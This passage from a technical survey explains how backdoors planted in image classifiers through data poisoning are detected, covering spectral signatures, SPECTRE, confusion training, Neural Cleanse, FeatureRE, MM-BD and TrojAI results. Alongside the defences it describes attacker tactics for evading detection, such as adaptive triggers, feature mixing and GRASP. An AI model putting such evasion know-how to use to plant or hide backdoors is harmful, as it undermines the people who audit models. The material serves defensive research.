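Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every image a score instead of dividing the class in two. For a class of $n$ images with average representation $\bar h$, let $M$ be the matrix whose rows are the centred representations $h(x_i)-\bar h$. Its top right singular vector is the direction along which the class varies most,

$$v=\underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \lVert Mu\rVert^2,$$

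and the score of image $i$ is its squared distance from the average along that direction,

$$\tau_i=\big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender supplies an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the poisoned share of a class, removes the $1.5\,\varepsilon n$ highest-scoring images from every class, and retrains. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, this discards 7.5% of every class, including classes with no poisoned images.

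The method works if the poisoned images dominate the direction $v$. Let the clean images of the class have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance $\Sigma_D$, let the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$, and write $\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_W$. If the poisoned share is $\varepsilon$, the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

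The last term is the extra variance that comes from having two groups, and it lies entirely along $\Delta$. When it is large compared with the ordinary variation, $v$ points roughly from one group to the other. Tran and colleagues proved that if neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, $\varepsilon$ is below one half, and

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

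then some threshold on the score has fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images below it. At $\varepsilon=10\%$ the means must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart, and at 1% about 24.5. The guarantee is also looser than it may look. In a class with 250 poisoned images, almost 250 clean ones could still lie above the threshold.

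The tests used a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with small triggers, such as a single pixel. When 250 stamped airplanes were labelled "bird", the attack succeeded 74.2% of the time. The defence missed 57 of these images, whereas in the other attacks with 250 images it missed between 0 and 24. Even with those 57 left in, the retrained network gave the attacker's label to 2.0% of stamped airplanes, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen poisoned images. The method did not work when applied directly to the pixels.

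### Robust covariance in SPECTRE

Clean images can vary more along some other direction than along $\Delta$. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along $\Delta$, and that 5% of the class is poisoned, with the same spread but shifted 8 units along $\Delta$. The variance along $\Delta$ is then $1+0.05\cdot0.95\cdot64\approx4$, while the variance along the other direction is 100. The top singular vector therefore points along the other direction and doesn't separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, even though the two groups are eight standard deviations apart along $\Delta$.

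Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, deal with this by whitening, which rescales the data so that the clean images vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images alone. In the example, whitening reduces the variance of 100 to 1 and leaves the variance along $\Delta$ at 4, so $\Delta$ becomes the top direction.

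The defender does not know which images are clean and can't use the ordinary covariance of the whole class, because it includes the extra variance from the poison. Whitening with it would shrink the 4 to 1 as well. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which stays accurate when a small share of the data is corrupted. Such estimators need far more images than dimensions, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class and the representations have 4,096 dimensions. SPECTRE first reduces the dimensions by keeping only the top $k$ singular directions, and it chooses $k$ automatically.

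The outlier score changes too. With $\tilde\Sigma$ for the covariance of the whitened data,

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}Q},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right).$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by $k$, which weights all directions equally. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, between these extremes, because the poison can spread over several directions or concentrate in one.

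They tested a one-pixel trigger on trucks labelled "deer". The table shows the attack success rate before any defence and after removal and retraining. It then shows how many poisoned images were detected using SPECTRE's score without whitening, with ordinary whitening and with robust whitening.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Caught: no whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
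|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0 | 51 | 124 |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral defence seemed to strengthen the attack. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the removal of clean images, but removing 187 clean deer raises the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so chance variation between training runs probably contributed. The defence's failure at 250 images also contrasts with the results of Tran and colleagues, who used a similar network and the same number of poisoned images. The two attacks used different trigger pixels and classes, which a defender would not know.

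Activation clustering did badly in the same comparison and left attack success rates of 82% to 90%. However, Hayase and colleagues removed only a random selection of $1.5\,\varepsilon n$ images from the suspicious cluster, which leaves many poisoned images behind whenever the cluster is larger than that.

SPECTRE still needs an estimate of the number of poisoned images. It finds the target class by computing the average score for each class and chooses the class with the highest average. This method identified the correct class for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

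### Combining the two detectors

Clustering and spectral scores use the same representations in different ways, so they might make different mistakes. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, combined them and tested the result on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of 28-by-28-pixel chest X-rays with 4,708 training images. The trigger was a white 3-by-3 patch near the bottom right corner. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set and trained a small residual network for ten epochs with each of five random seeds, for a total of 40 runs.

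The spectral part of the detector replaces each score with its percentile rank $\hat s_i$ within the class, from 0 to 1. The clustering part sets a flag $f_i=1$ for images in the smaller cluster, provided that this cluster holds at most 35% of the class, and $f_i=0$ otherwise. The fused score is

$$g_i=\tfrac12\hat s_i+\tfrac12 f_i.$$

A stricter "agreement" rule marks an image only if $f_i=1$ and $\hat s_i\ge0.9$.

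The table gives averages over the five seeds. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of marked images that are poisoned. The "ceiling" column follows from the class sizes and is not among Tamang's results.

| Dataset, poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Ceiling | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Fused AUROC | Precision of agreement rule |
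|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.0% | 0.545 | undefined |

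The ceiling exists because every class has images with ranks up to 1. Even if the poisoned images fill the top ranks of the target class, many clean images from other classes rank just as high. On the X-rays, the spectral score almost reaches the ceiling, so it ranks images within the target class nearly perfectly. The fused score does better mainly because the clustering flag identifies the target class.

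The agreement rule has a similar limit because it can mark only the top tenth of a class. In one run with 5% of the X-rays poisoned, the target class held 1,449 images, 235 of them poisoned. The rule marked 145 images, all of them poisoned, and missed the other 90. So although the rule has perfect precision in the table, it can miss many poisoned images. Clustering alone found all 235 in this run with no false alarms.

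Clean data also caused false alarms. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged nothing with three of the seeds, but flagged 1,731 images (3.5% of the training set) and 1,499 images (3.0%) with the other two. Some of these images also met the agreement rule, so its precision there was zero. Tamang offers no firm explanation. The counts would fit a single clean class of 5,000 images whose smaller cluster held 34.6% or 30.0% of it, under the 35% limit. Clean MNIST classes had also split that unevenly. Clean X-rays caused no false alarms.

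### When half of the class is poisoned

At a 10% rate on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, yet clustering flagged nothing and the spectral score was close to chance. Both detectors look for a suspicious minority, and there was none. If the target class originally makes up a share $q$ of the training set and the attacker relabels a share $r$ of the whole set, the poisoned share of the class is

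$$\varepsilon=\frac{r}{q+r}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $q=0.1$, which gives the shares in the table. The 5% attack's share was 33.3%, just under the 35% limit. The 10% attack's share was over the limit, so the detector could not flag a cluster that matched the true division between poisoned and clean images. Raising the limit to 50% would not help, because the smaller of two clusters never exceeds half, so the detector would flag a cluster in every class. Tamang did not check whether the unflagged clusters matched the poisoned and clean images.

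The spectral score has no such limit, and Tamang leaves its failure unexplained. The algebra in the proof by Tran and colleagues suggests a cause. The average of the whole class lies between the two groups, nearer to the larger one. Measured from that average, the clean group is centred at $\varepsilon\Delta$ and the poisoned group at $-(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. After squaring, the typical scores that come from these offsets have the ratio

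$$\frac{\text{poisoned}}{\text{clean}}=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

This ratio is 100 at a 1% poisoning rate, 4 at 5% and exactly 1 at 10%. At 10%, half of the target class is poisoned, so the two groups lie equally far from the average on opposite sides, and squaring removes the sign that distinguishes them. The score can then be uninformative even if the groups are perfectly separate. The measured AUROC of 0.545 corresponds to about 0.58 within the target class, close to what this explanation predicts. Nobody has yet confirmed the explanation on Tamang's networks, which would only require plotting the projections before squaring them.

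Exclusionary reclassification does not assume that poisoned images are a minority, so it might still work here. Its margin would be narrower than in the original tests because the stamped images come from nine classes and $p$ counts only the largest of them.

### Groups that do not separate

A more basic objection is that ordinary training need not separate poisoned images from clean ones. The theorem behind spectral signatures assumes that the two groups' means are far apart, but does not prove it. Qi and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can leave the groups mixed in a network trained from scratch, with silhouette scores of about 0.1, compared with more than 0.25 for six standard attacks. The data may therefore be poisoned even if a detector finds no second cluster.

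The separation between poisoned and clean images also varies when the attacker does not try to reduce it. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that a blended overlay separated less clearly at a 0.1% poisoning rate than at 1%, and that the separation differed between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Separation also depends on the network. For Adap-Blend, one of the attacks designed to reduce separation, the two groups were much more distinct in a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights than in a ResNet-20 with 270,000. A defender can use the larger network for detection and a different one for the final classifier.

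The groups may also separate in a layer that the defender does not examine. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the most revealing layer changes with the attack, especially when the attacker gives stamped images many different labels. Their method puts the feature maps from every hidden layer on a common scale and takes an unusually high or low value from each. It then divides the whole training set into two clusters and treats as poisoned the one that holds together over a wider range of density levels before breaking into smaller clusters. Hou and colleagues report that this works against 22 attacks and requires no clean images. Because the rule does not assume that the poisoned cluster is the smaller one, it may also be less vulnerable when half of a class is poisoned.

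### Confusion training with a small trusted set

A defender with a few images known to be clean can create a difference between the two groups instead of hoping that one appears. The method that Qi and colleagues propose, confusion training, makes the network forget the intended features while it keeps the trigger. It starts from the network trained on the poisoned data. Each further training step combines a batch $(x,y)$ from that data with a batch of trusted images $x'$ that carry random wrong labels $y^*$, and minimises

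$$\frac{L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+(\lambda-1)\,L\big(f_\theta(x'),y^*\big)}{\lambda},$$

with $\lambda-1$ above 1 so that the wrong labels count for more. The labels $y^*$ change at every step, which prevents the network from memorising them.

The wrong labels on the trusted images destroy the network's link between wings and "airplane", but its link between the stamp and "airplane" survives because no trusted image carries the stamp. Afterwards the network misclassifies most clean training images but still predicts the attached label for poisoned ones, so images whose attached label it predicts are suspects. The defender discards the images with the highest loss and repeats the procedure on the rest, where poison is more concentrated. The final check covers only classes that look like the attack's targets.

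Between 250 and 2,000 trusted images are enough for CIFAR-10. They don't need to come with labels, because the backdoored network classifies ordinary images well enough to label them. The next table compares the methods using Qi and colleagues' measurements over three runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

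| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 15.0% | – / 3.5% | – / 7.5% | – / 2.2% |
| BadNets | 100% / 4.2% | 100% / 2.5% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.0% |
| Blended overlay | 91.8% / 4.2% | 65.6% / 3.6% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.6% |
| Turner's clean-label attack | 58.7% / 4.3% | 0% / 5.6% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 0.7% |
| WaNet | 87.2% / 48.0% | 94.8% / 3.8% | 88.7% / 22.7% | 96.5% / 0.3% |
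| Adap-Patch | 1.1% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.8% | 77.8% / 2.0% | 96.0% / 2.8% |
| Adap-Blend | 51.6% / 4.4% | 0% / 3.6% | 90.2% / 2.0% | 96.2% / 3.5% |

SPECTRE's performance drops far more than confusion training's when the dataset changes. On German traffic signs, SPECTRE found none of the images poisoned with WaNet, while confusion training found 99.6% of them.

Using trusted images does not guarantee detection. SCAn, another clustering method that uses them, found none of the Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend images on either dataset. The advantage of confusion training seems to come from changing the network, which works regardless of how far apart the groups were initially. The trusted images must be free of the trigger, because stamped images with random labels would weaken the link between the trigger and its target label, which the method needs to preserve. Confusion training also flagged 2.2% of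 unpoisoned CIFAR-10, or about 1,100 images. Deleting that many images does little harm, but flagging them is not evidence that a dataset was poisoned.

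## Reconstructing a trigger from a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished network has no training images to inspect. But a defender can use the network's weights to calculate how a small change to any pixel affects each label's score, then search for one change that makes the network assign the same label to many different images. Researchers call this search trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion.

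### The premise

To make a clean network label every frog, truck and cat an airplane, a defender has to change a large part of each picture. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, a few pixels in the corner are enough. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network give label $i$ to images from all the other classes. If the attacker planted the trigger $T_t$ for the target label $t$, the premise is

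$$\delta_t\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\delta_i .$$

The first inequality must hold for any trigger that works on every image, since the trigger is a change that makes the model label them all $t$. The second is an assumption that holds only if the attacker chose a small trigger and every other label is hard to reach.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this premise into a detector. It describes a candidate trigger by the mask $m$ and pattern $v$ of the BadNets formula. The defender knows neither. For a label $t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the defender solves

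$$\min_{m,v}\ \sum_{x\in X} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot v),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the stamped images receive label $t$. The second is a size penalty, where $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. If the mask contains only zeros and ones, this is the number of pixels that the trigger replaces. The search uses gradient steps, as training does, but it changes only $m$ and $v$, not the network's weights. Each value in the mask can be anywhere between 0 and 1 so that the search can adjust it gradually.

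The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If it is too low, the mask can spread over the whole picture, and if it is too high, the pattern no longer changes the model's prediction to $t$. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the model keeps classifying more than 99% of the images as $t$.

The defender does not know the target label either, so they repeat the search for every label. A network with ten classes yields ten masks, and the defender then checks whether one of them is abnormally small.

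### The anomaly index

Let $s_i$ be the mask size for label $i$. Neural Cleanse measures how far each size lies from the median, relative to the typical distance:

$$\text{index}_i=\frac{|s_i-\operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{med}_j|s_j-\operatorname{med}(s)|}.$$

The median distance in the denominator is called the median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

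Here is an invented example with ten labels.

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 58 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 63 | 59 | 61 | 57 | 9 |
| Distance from median | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 50.5 |
| Index | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 13.6 |

The median size is 59.5. The median distance from it is 2.5, which becomes about 3.7 after scaling. Label 9 is 50.5 below the median, so its index is $50.5/3.7$, or about 13.6. The standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. The sizes have a mean of 54.9 and a standard deviation of 15.6, which puts label 9 only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. With ten numbers, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

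The threshold of 2 is relative, so it can easily produce false alarms. If the mask for label 9 had measured 50 instead of 9, its index would still have been 2.6, even though the next smallest mask is 55. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, the test would flag about one in five clean ten-class networks by chance.

### What the search finds

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks. Four, including one for MNIST and one for GTSRB, had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image, planted by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two were face recognition networks from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The highest anomaly index was above 3 in all six networks and below 2 in their clean counterparts. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse found the target label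 but also flagged 23 clean labels.

On MNIST and GTSRB, the reconstructed triggers appeared in the same corner as the planted ones and were slightly smaller. The planted square had 16 pixels, while the masks added up to 12.0 and 14.7. In the two networks from the earlier attack, the reconstructed trigger appeared in a different part of the image and was far smaller than the planted one, with a mask of 311 compared with 3,481 in one case. All the reconstructed triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of images. The search therefore finds a small change that has the backdoor's effect but may look nothing like the attacker's trigger. This is enough to detect the backdoor, and often enough to retrain the network to ignore the trigger.

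Searching every label of the network that recognizes 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 14.6 seconds per label. To save time, Wang, Yao and colleagues stopped all the searches early, then finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and, for comparison, 100 random labels. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the target label.

### Where the premise fails

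A large trigger can make the target label's mask too large to stand out from the others. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Beyond 14 by 14, about 19% of the image, the target label's mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on a face dataset with 1,283 classes. More classes seem to raise the limit, because clean labels then need larger masks.

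The outlier test can fail when several labels are backdoor targets, even if every search succeeds. Suppose five of ten labels have masks of 10 pixels and the other five have masks of 60. The median is 35 and every label is 25 away from it, so every index is about 0.7 and no label stands out. On traffic signs, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, although the searches still recovered the right trigger for each. A person looking at the masks could have noticed the problem.

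The first inequality fails if the trigger works only on images from some classes, as in the first BadNets attacks, where one stamped digit received the label of another. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target labels, which is 90 pairs for ten classes. This search worked in a test with one such backdoor on MNIST.

A mask and a pattern cannot describe every trigger. For example, no fixed pattern reproduces WaNet's warp on all images. A blended overlay fits the formula, but its mask covers the whole image, so the penalty on mask size pushes the search away from it.

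The last problem is that clean networks can appear to have backdoors. Some labels are easy to reach because their classes have strong features, so they can look like an attacker's target labels. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) ran Neural Cleanse five times on each of ten clean networks per dataset. It raised a false alarm in 28% of the runs on CIFAR-10, 38% on GTSRB and 90% on a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet. Such an alarm could point to either a statistical outlier or a natural backdoor.

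### Searching among the network's features

A trigger that changes every pixel may still change only a few of the network's activations. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a small group of activations in backdoored networks took nearly the same values on most triggered images, whatever else the images showed. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for such a group.

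FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer into a first part $A$, which turns an image into activations, and a second part $B$, which turns activations into a label. It looks for a mask $u$ over the activations and for a small neural network $G$ that alters images. With $s$ for the average of $u\odot A(G(x))$ over the clean images, it solves

$$\min_{G,u}\ L\big(B((1-u)\odot A(x)+u\odot s),\,t\big).$$

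In words, overwriting a few activations of an ordinary image with the shared values $s$ should be enough to produce label $t$. Without further limits, the search could choose activations that no realistic image produces. FeatureRE therefore adds three constraints:

- $G(x)$ must stay close to $x$, with a difference of at most 0.15;
- the masked activations must vary little between altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25;
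- $u$ may cover at most 5% of the activations.

FeatureRE searches every pair of source and target labels. It flags a network as backdoored if overwriting the activations makes the network predict the target label for more than 80% of images, so it does not need most labels to be clean. In a test where the attacker moved every class to the next label, FeatureRE detected nine of ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones.

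Wang, Mei and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with K-Arm, a faster method related to Neural Cleanse that also searches for the trigger in pixel space. They used 20 backdoored networks for each attack.

| Trigger | Networks found by K-Arm | Networks found by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20 | 20 |
| Image filter | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet | 9 | 18 |
| Pattern that changes with the image | 2 | 19 |

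K-Arm raised no false alarms on 20 clean networks, and FeatureRE raised one. Across all the datasets in the main comparison, where half the networks were clean, FeatureRE correctly identified 93% of the networks as clean or backdoored. It used ten clean images per class, and its accuracy fell considerably with fewer.

An attacker who controls training can break the pattern that FeatureRE looks for. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a loss term that mixed the trigger's features with ordinary ones, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The mixing also lowered the backdoored network's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.7%.

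### Separating the benign features first

BTI-DBF, published in 2024, starts from what the defender already has, which is clean images and the network's correct answers on them. It first looks for the activations that the network needs for those answers, and treats the rest as candidates for the backdoor. As *BAN* (2024) describes it, the first step solves

$$\min_u\ L\big(B(u\odot A(x)),\,y\big)-L\big(B((1-u)\odot A(x)),\,y\big),$$

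where $y$ is the correct label. The activations inside the mask should be enough to classify the image, and those outside should fail to classify it. In the second step, BTI-DBF looks for a change to the image that leaves the first group almost unaltered and changes the second as much as possible.

The formula has no size penalty. *BAN* points out that this rewards a mask full of ones, which keeps every activation in the benign group and leaves none for the second step. *BAN* replaces the first step with a version that avoids this failure.

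BTI-DBF also has difficulty with triggers that cover the image. On CIFAR-10, *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended overlay differed greatly from the real one. *Checkerboard* tested it on a dense pattern with 5% of the clean data available. The network spread images with the reconstructed trigger almost evenly over all the classes, so the reconstruction did not work as a trigger. One plausible reason is that such a pattern overlaps the picture's content everywhere, which makes the two hard to separate.

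### Maximising the margin without clean images

All these methods use clean images and some assumption about the form of the trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, dropped both. If $g_k(z)$ is the network's score for class $k$ on an input $z$, before softmax, MM-BD computes for every class

$$M_t=\max_z\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\neq t}g_k(z)\Big].$$

The maximum margin for class $t$ is the largest lead over all other classes that any input can give it. The search for this input starts from several random images and keeps the result with the largest margin. A backdoored network tends to overfit to its trigger, so an input can push the target label's score unusually far ahead. A statistical test then checks whether one class has an abnormally large margin, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for an abnormally small mask.

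MM-BD needs no search over source classes and runs faster than many earlier detectors. But it produces a whole artificial image rather than a change that could be applied to other images, so it can indicate a target label without recovering a trigger. It also relies on a high attack success rate. An attacker who controls training could try to keep the margin normal, but this requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues found slow.

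### Removing a class's own features from the search

A class with distinctive features can also have a large margin in a clean network. Yang, Miller and Kesidis propose class subspace orthogonalisation, which makes the search avoid those features. They motivate it with a linear classifier in which each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, and the class's score for an input $y$ is $w_k\cdot y$. For inputs of length 1, the highest possible score of class $k$ is the length of $w_k$.

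Suppose the target label's weight vector has a component of length 8 from ordinary features and another of length 5 from the trigger, at right angles to the first. Its length is $\sqrt{64+25}\approx9.4$. A clean class with strong features could have a weight vector of length 10, so the target label would not stand out. If we allow only inputs at right angles to the clean examples of the class under test, a clean class's highest score falls to 0, because its weight vector is a combination of those examples. The target label can still score 5 because of its trigger component.

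A deep network does not separate the two so neatly, so the method uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. It first finds the features of each class $t$ with a mask $u_t$, using the same formula as BTI-DBF's first step but only images from that class. With $D_t$ for these clean images, it then penalises the similarity between the activations of the candidate $z$ and the features of the class:

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\!\Big(0,\ \cos\big(A(z),\,u_t\odot A(x)\big)\Big).$$

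A defender can add $\lambda C_t$ to the objective of Neural Cleanse, MM-BD or another detector. Ten clean images per class were enough in the tests.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis kept the poisoning rates near the lowest at which each attack still worked, such as 0.1% of CIFAR-10 for BadNets. For each attack, they trained ten networks and ran each detector on them five times. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the right target label. The first column of results gives the share of runs on clean networks without a false alarm, and "CSO" stands for the added penalty.

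| Detector | Clean networks | BadNets (0.1%) | Blended (5%) | WaNet (5%) | Turner's clean-label attack (5%) | BppAttack (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 82% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse + CSO | 70% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 4% | 18% |
| BTI-DBF, low threshold | 0% | 72% | 100% | 34% | 4% | 6% |
| BTI-DBF, high threshold | 40% | 12% | 48% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| MM-BD | 86% | 82% | 98% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
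| MM-BD + CSO | 96% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 76% | 36% |

The penalty helped MM-BD most where MM-BD had been weakest, and cut its false alarms from 14% to 4%. It did not reduce false alarms for Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF's original rule flagged every clean network as backdoored, so Yang, Miller and Kesidis added thresholds, and its results depend heavily on those thresholds. Since each column covers only ten networks, differences of a few points mean little.

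The poisoning rate explains part of the gap between these results and earlier ones. BTI-DBF's original tests showed 100% detection of BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 72% here. With more poisoned images, MM-BD also did much better, with or without the penalty.

Attacks that affect only one source class were harder to find. MM-BD with the penalty detected such a WaNet backdoor in 20% of runs. Yang, Miller and Kesidis made these attacks even harder to detect by adding training images from the other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger on those classes. For BadNets, this lowered detection by Neural Cleanse from 94% to 48%, and by MM-BD with the penalty from 96% to 70%.

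They also tried to defeat their own method with a trigger made from the target class's features. The target label was "dog", and the trigger was a randomly chosen 8-by-8 piece of a dog's face, blended into the image. MM-BD with the penalty still found the backdoor in every run at blend ratios up to 0.5, and in 90% of runs at 0.8.

### How many queries a search needs

A defender who can only send images to a network and read the predicted labels has no gradients to follow, so the main concern is how many queries the search takes. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, studied how few are needed when the defender knows the target label and has a list of candidate triggers. They count a search as successful if it finds any trigger whose attack success rate reaches a chosen threshold, whether or not it is the planted one.

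The simplest strategy is to draw candidates at random and test each on several images. If a share $\rho$ of the candidates work and the allowed probability of failure is $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$\frac1\rho\ln\frac2\delta$$

candidates. With one working candidate in a thousand and a 5% chance of failure, that is 3,689 candidates. Suppose also that every candidate's success rate is at least 0.2 above or below the threshold. Their formula then asks for 158 test images per candidate, and the total is about 583,000 queries.

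A defender who chooses each query based on earlier answers can do far better, but how much better depends on the wrong labels. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of $H$ possible networks, FAST and SLOW. Every candidate trigger has the same success rate on corresponding networks in the two families, and for every query, the number of networks that give each label is also the same. The families differ in which networks give which label. In FAST, the wrong labels split most of the remaining possibilities in half, whereas in SLOW a query may rule out only one network.

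The best strategy needs at most $\log_2(2H/3)$ queries in FAST and $H/3-1$ in SLOW. These limits first differ at $H=24$, where they are 4 and 7, and for $H=48$ they are 5 and 15. If the defender learns only whether the answer was the target label, both families need $H-1$ queries, or 23 for $H=24$. Hwang and Seok trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that reproduced these families for $H=12$, 24 and 48, using one fixed source image, and confirmed the predicted numbers.

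Real defenders do not have a short list that is certain to contain the trigger, so these figures do not estimate the effort a real search would take. They do show that two backdoors with equal success rates can differ widely in how hard they are to find. Recording every returned label is also useful, because discarding the wrong ones can lengthen a search from 4 queries to 23.

### Cost and model size in TrojAI

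Reese and colleagues report that trigger reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. In the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the best reconstruction-based detector separated backdoored networks from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.93. In the September 2022 round, the best AUROC was 0.86. The details of the method mattered, since another team's detector scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of the earlier rounds.

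Much of the work went into making the search faster. K-Arm switches between labels instead of finishing the search for one before starting the next. At each step it chooses a label partly at random, favouring labels whose masks are small or shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early method. The randomness means any label can still be chosen, which mattered in one TrojAI network where the target label's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation.

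Networks that locate several objects in one picture take longer to scan, because the defender also has to choose an object to attack and a place for the trigger. The first TrojAI round with such networks allowed ten minutes per network, but existing methods averaged 50 hours. A new method, ODSCAN, needed a few hundred seconds. It uses a few clean images to pick likely pairs of source and target labels, then focuses on the detections that respond most strongly to the candidate trigger.

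Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, analysing the weights, had trouble with large networks because a backdoor's effect became statistically insignificant among so many weights. Reconstruction relies on the network's behaviour instead. In a network of any size, the trigger must change the output, and gradients can be followed from the output back to the input. This explanation is likely, but the competition did not isolate the effect of size. In the February 2023 object-detection round, reconstruction scored 0.93 and one weight-based detector scored 0.52, but that round also mixed several datasets and architectures. On the September 2022 image classifiers, the same weight-based detector had scored 0.99, compared with 0.86 for reconstruction.

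An attacker can also make the gradients less useful. Gradient search works best when imperfect copies of the trigger already activate the backdoor, because it can then improve them step by step. The GRASP attack trains the network to respond to a narrower range of trigger variants. Reese and colleagues report that it evades gradient-based reconstruction while the planted trigger still works.

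## Checking inputs while the model is in use

During an attack, some of the incoming images a defender checks contain the real trigger, but the defender does not know which ones or where the trigger is in each image.

### Dominance and confidence

In a network with a BadNets backdoor, the stamp overrides the frog. If somebody swaps the frog for a truck, the answer should still be "airplane" as long as the stamp is visible. This property is dominance: a triggered image keeps its predicted label when the rest of the image is disturbed. If $f(x)$ is the predicted label and $d$ a random disturbance, a defender can estimate

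$$D(x)=\Pr_d\big[f(d(x))=f(x)\big]$$

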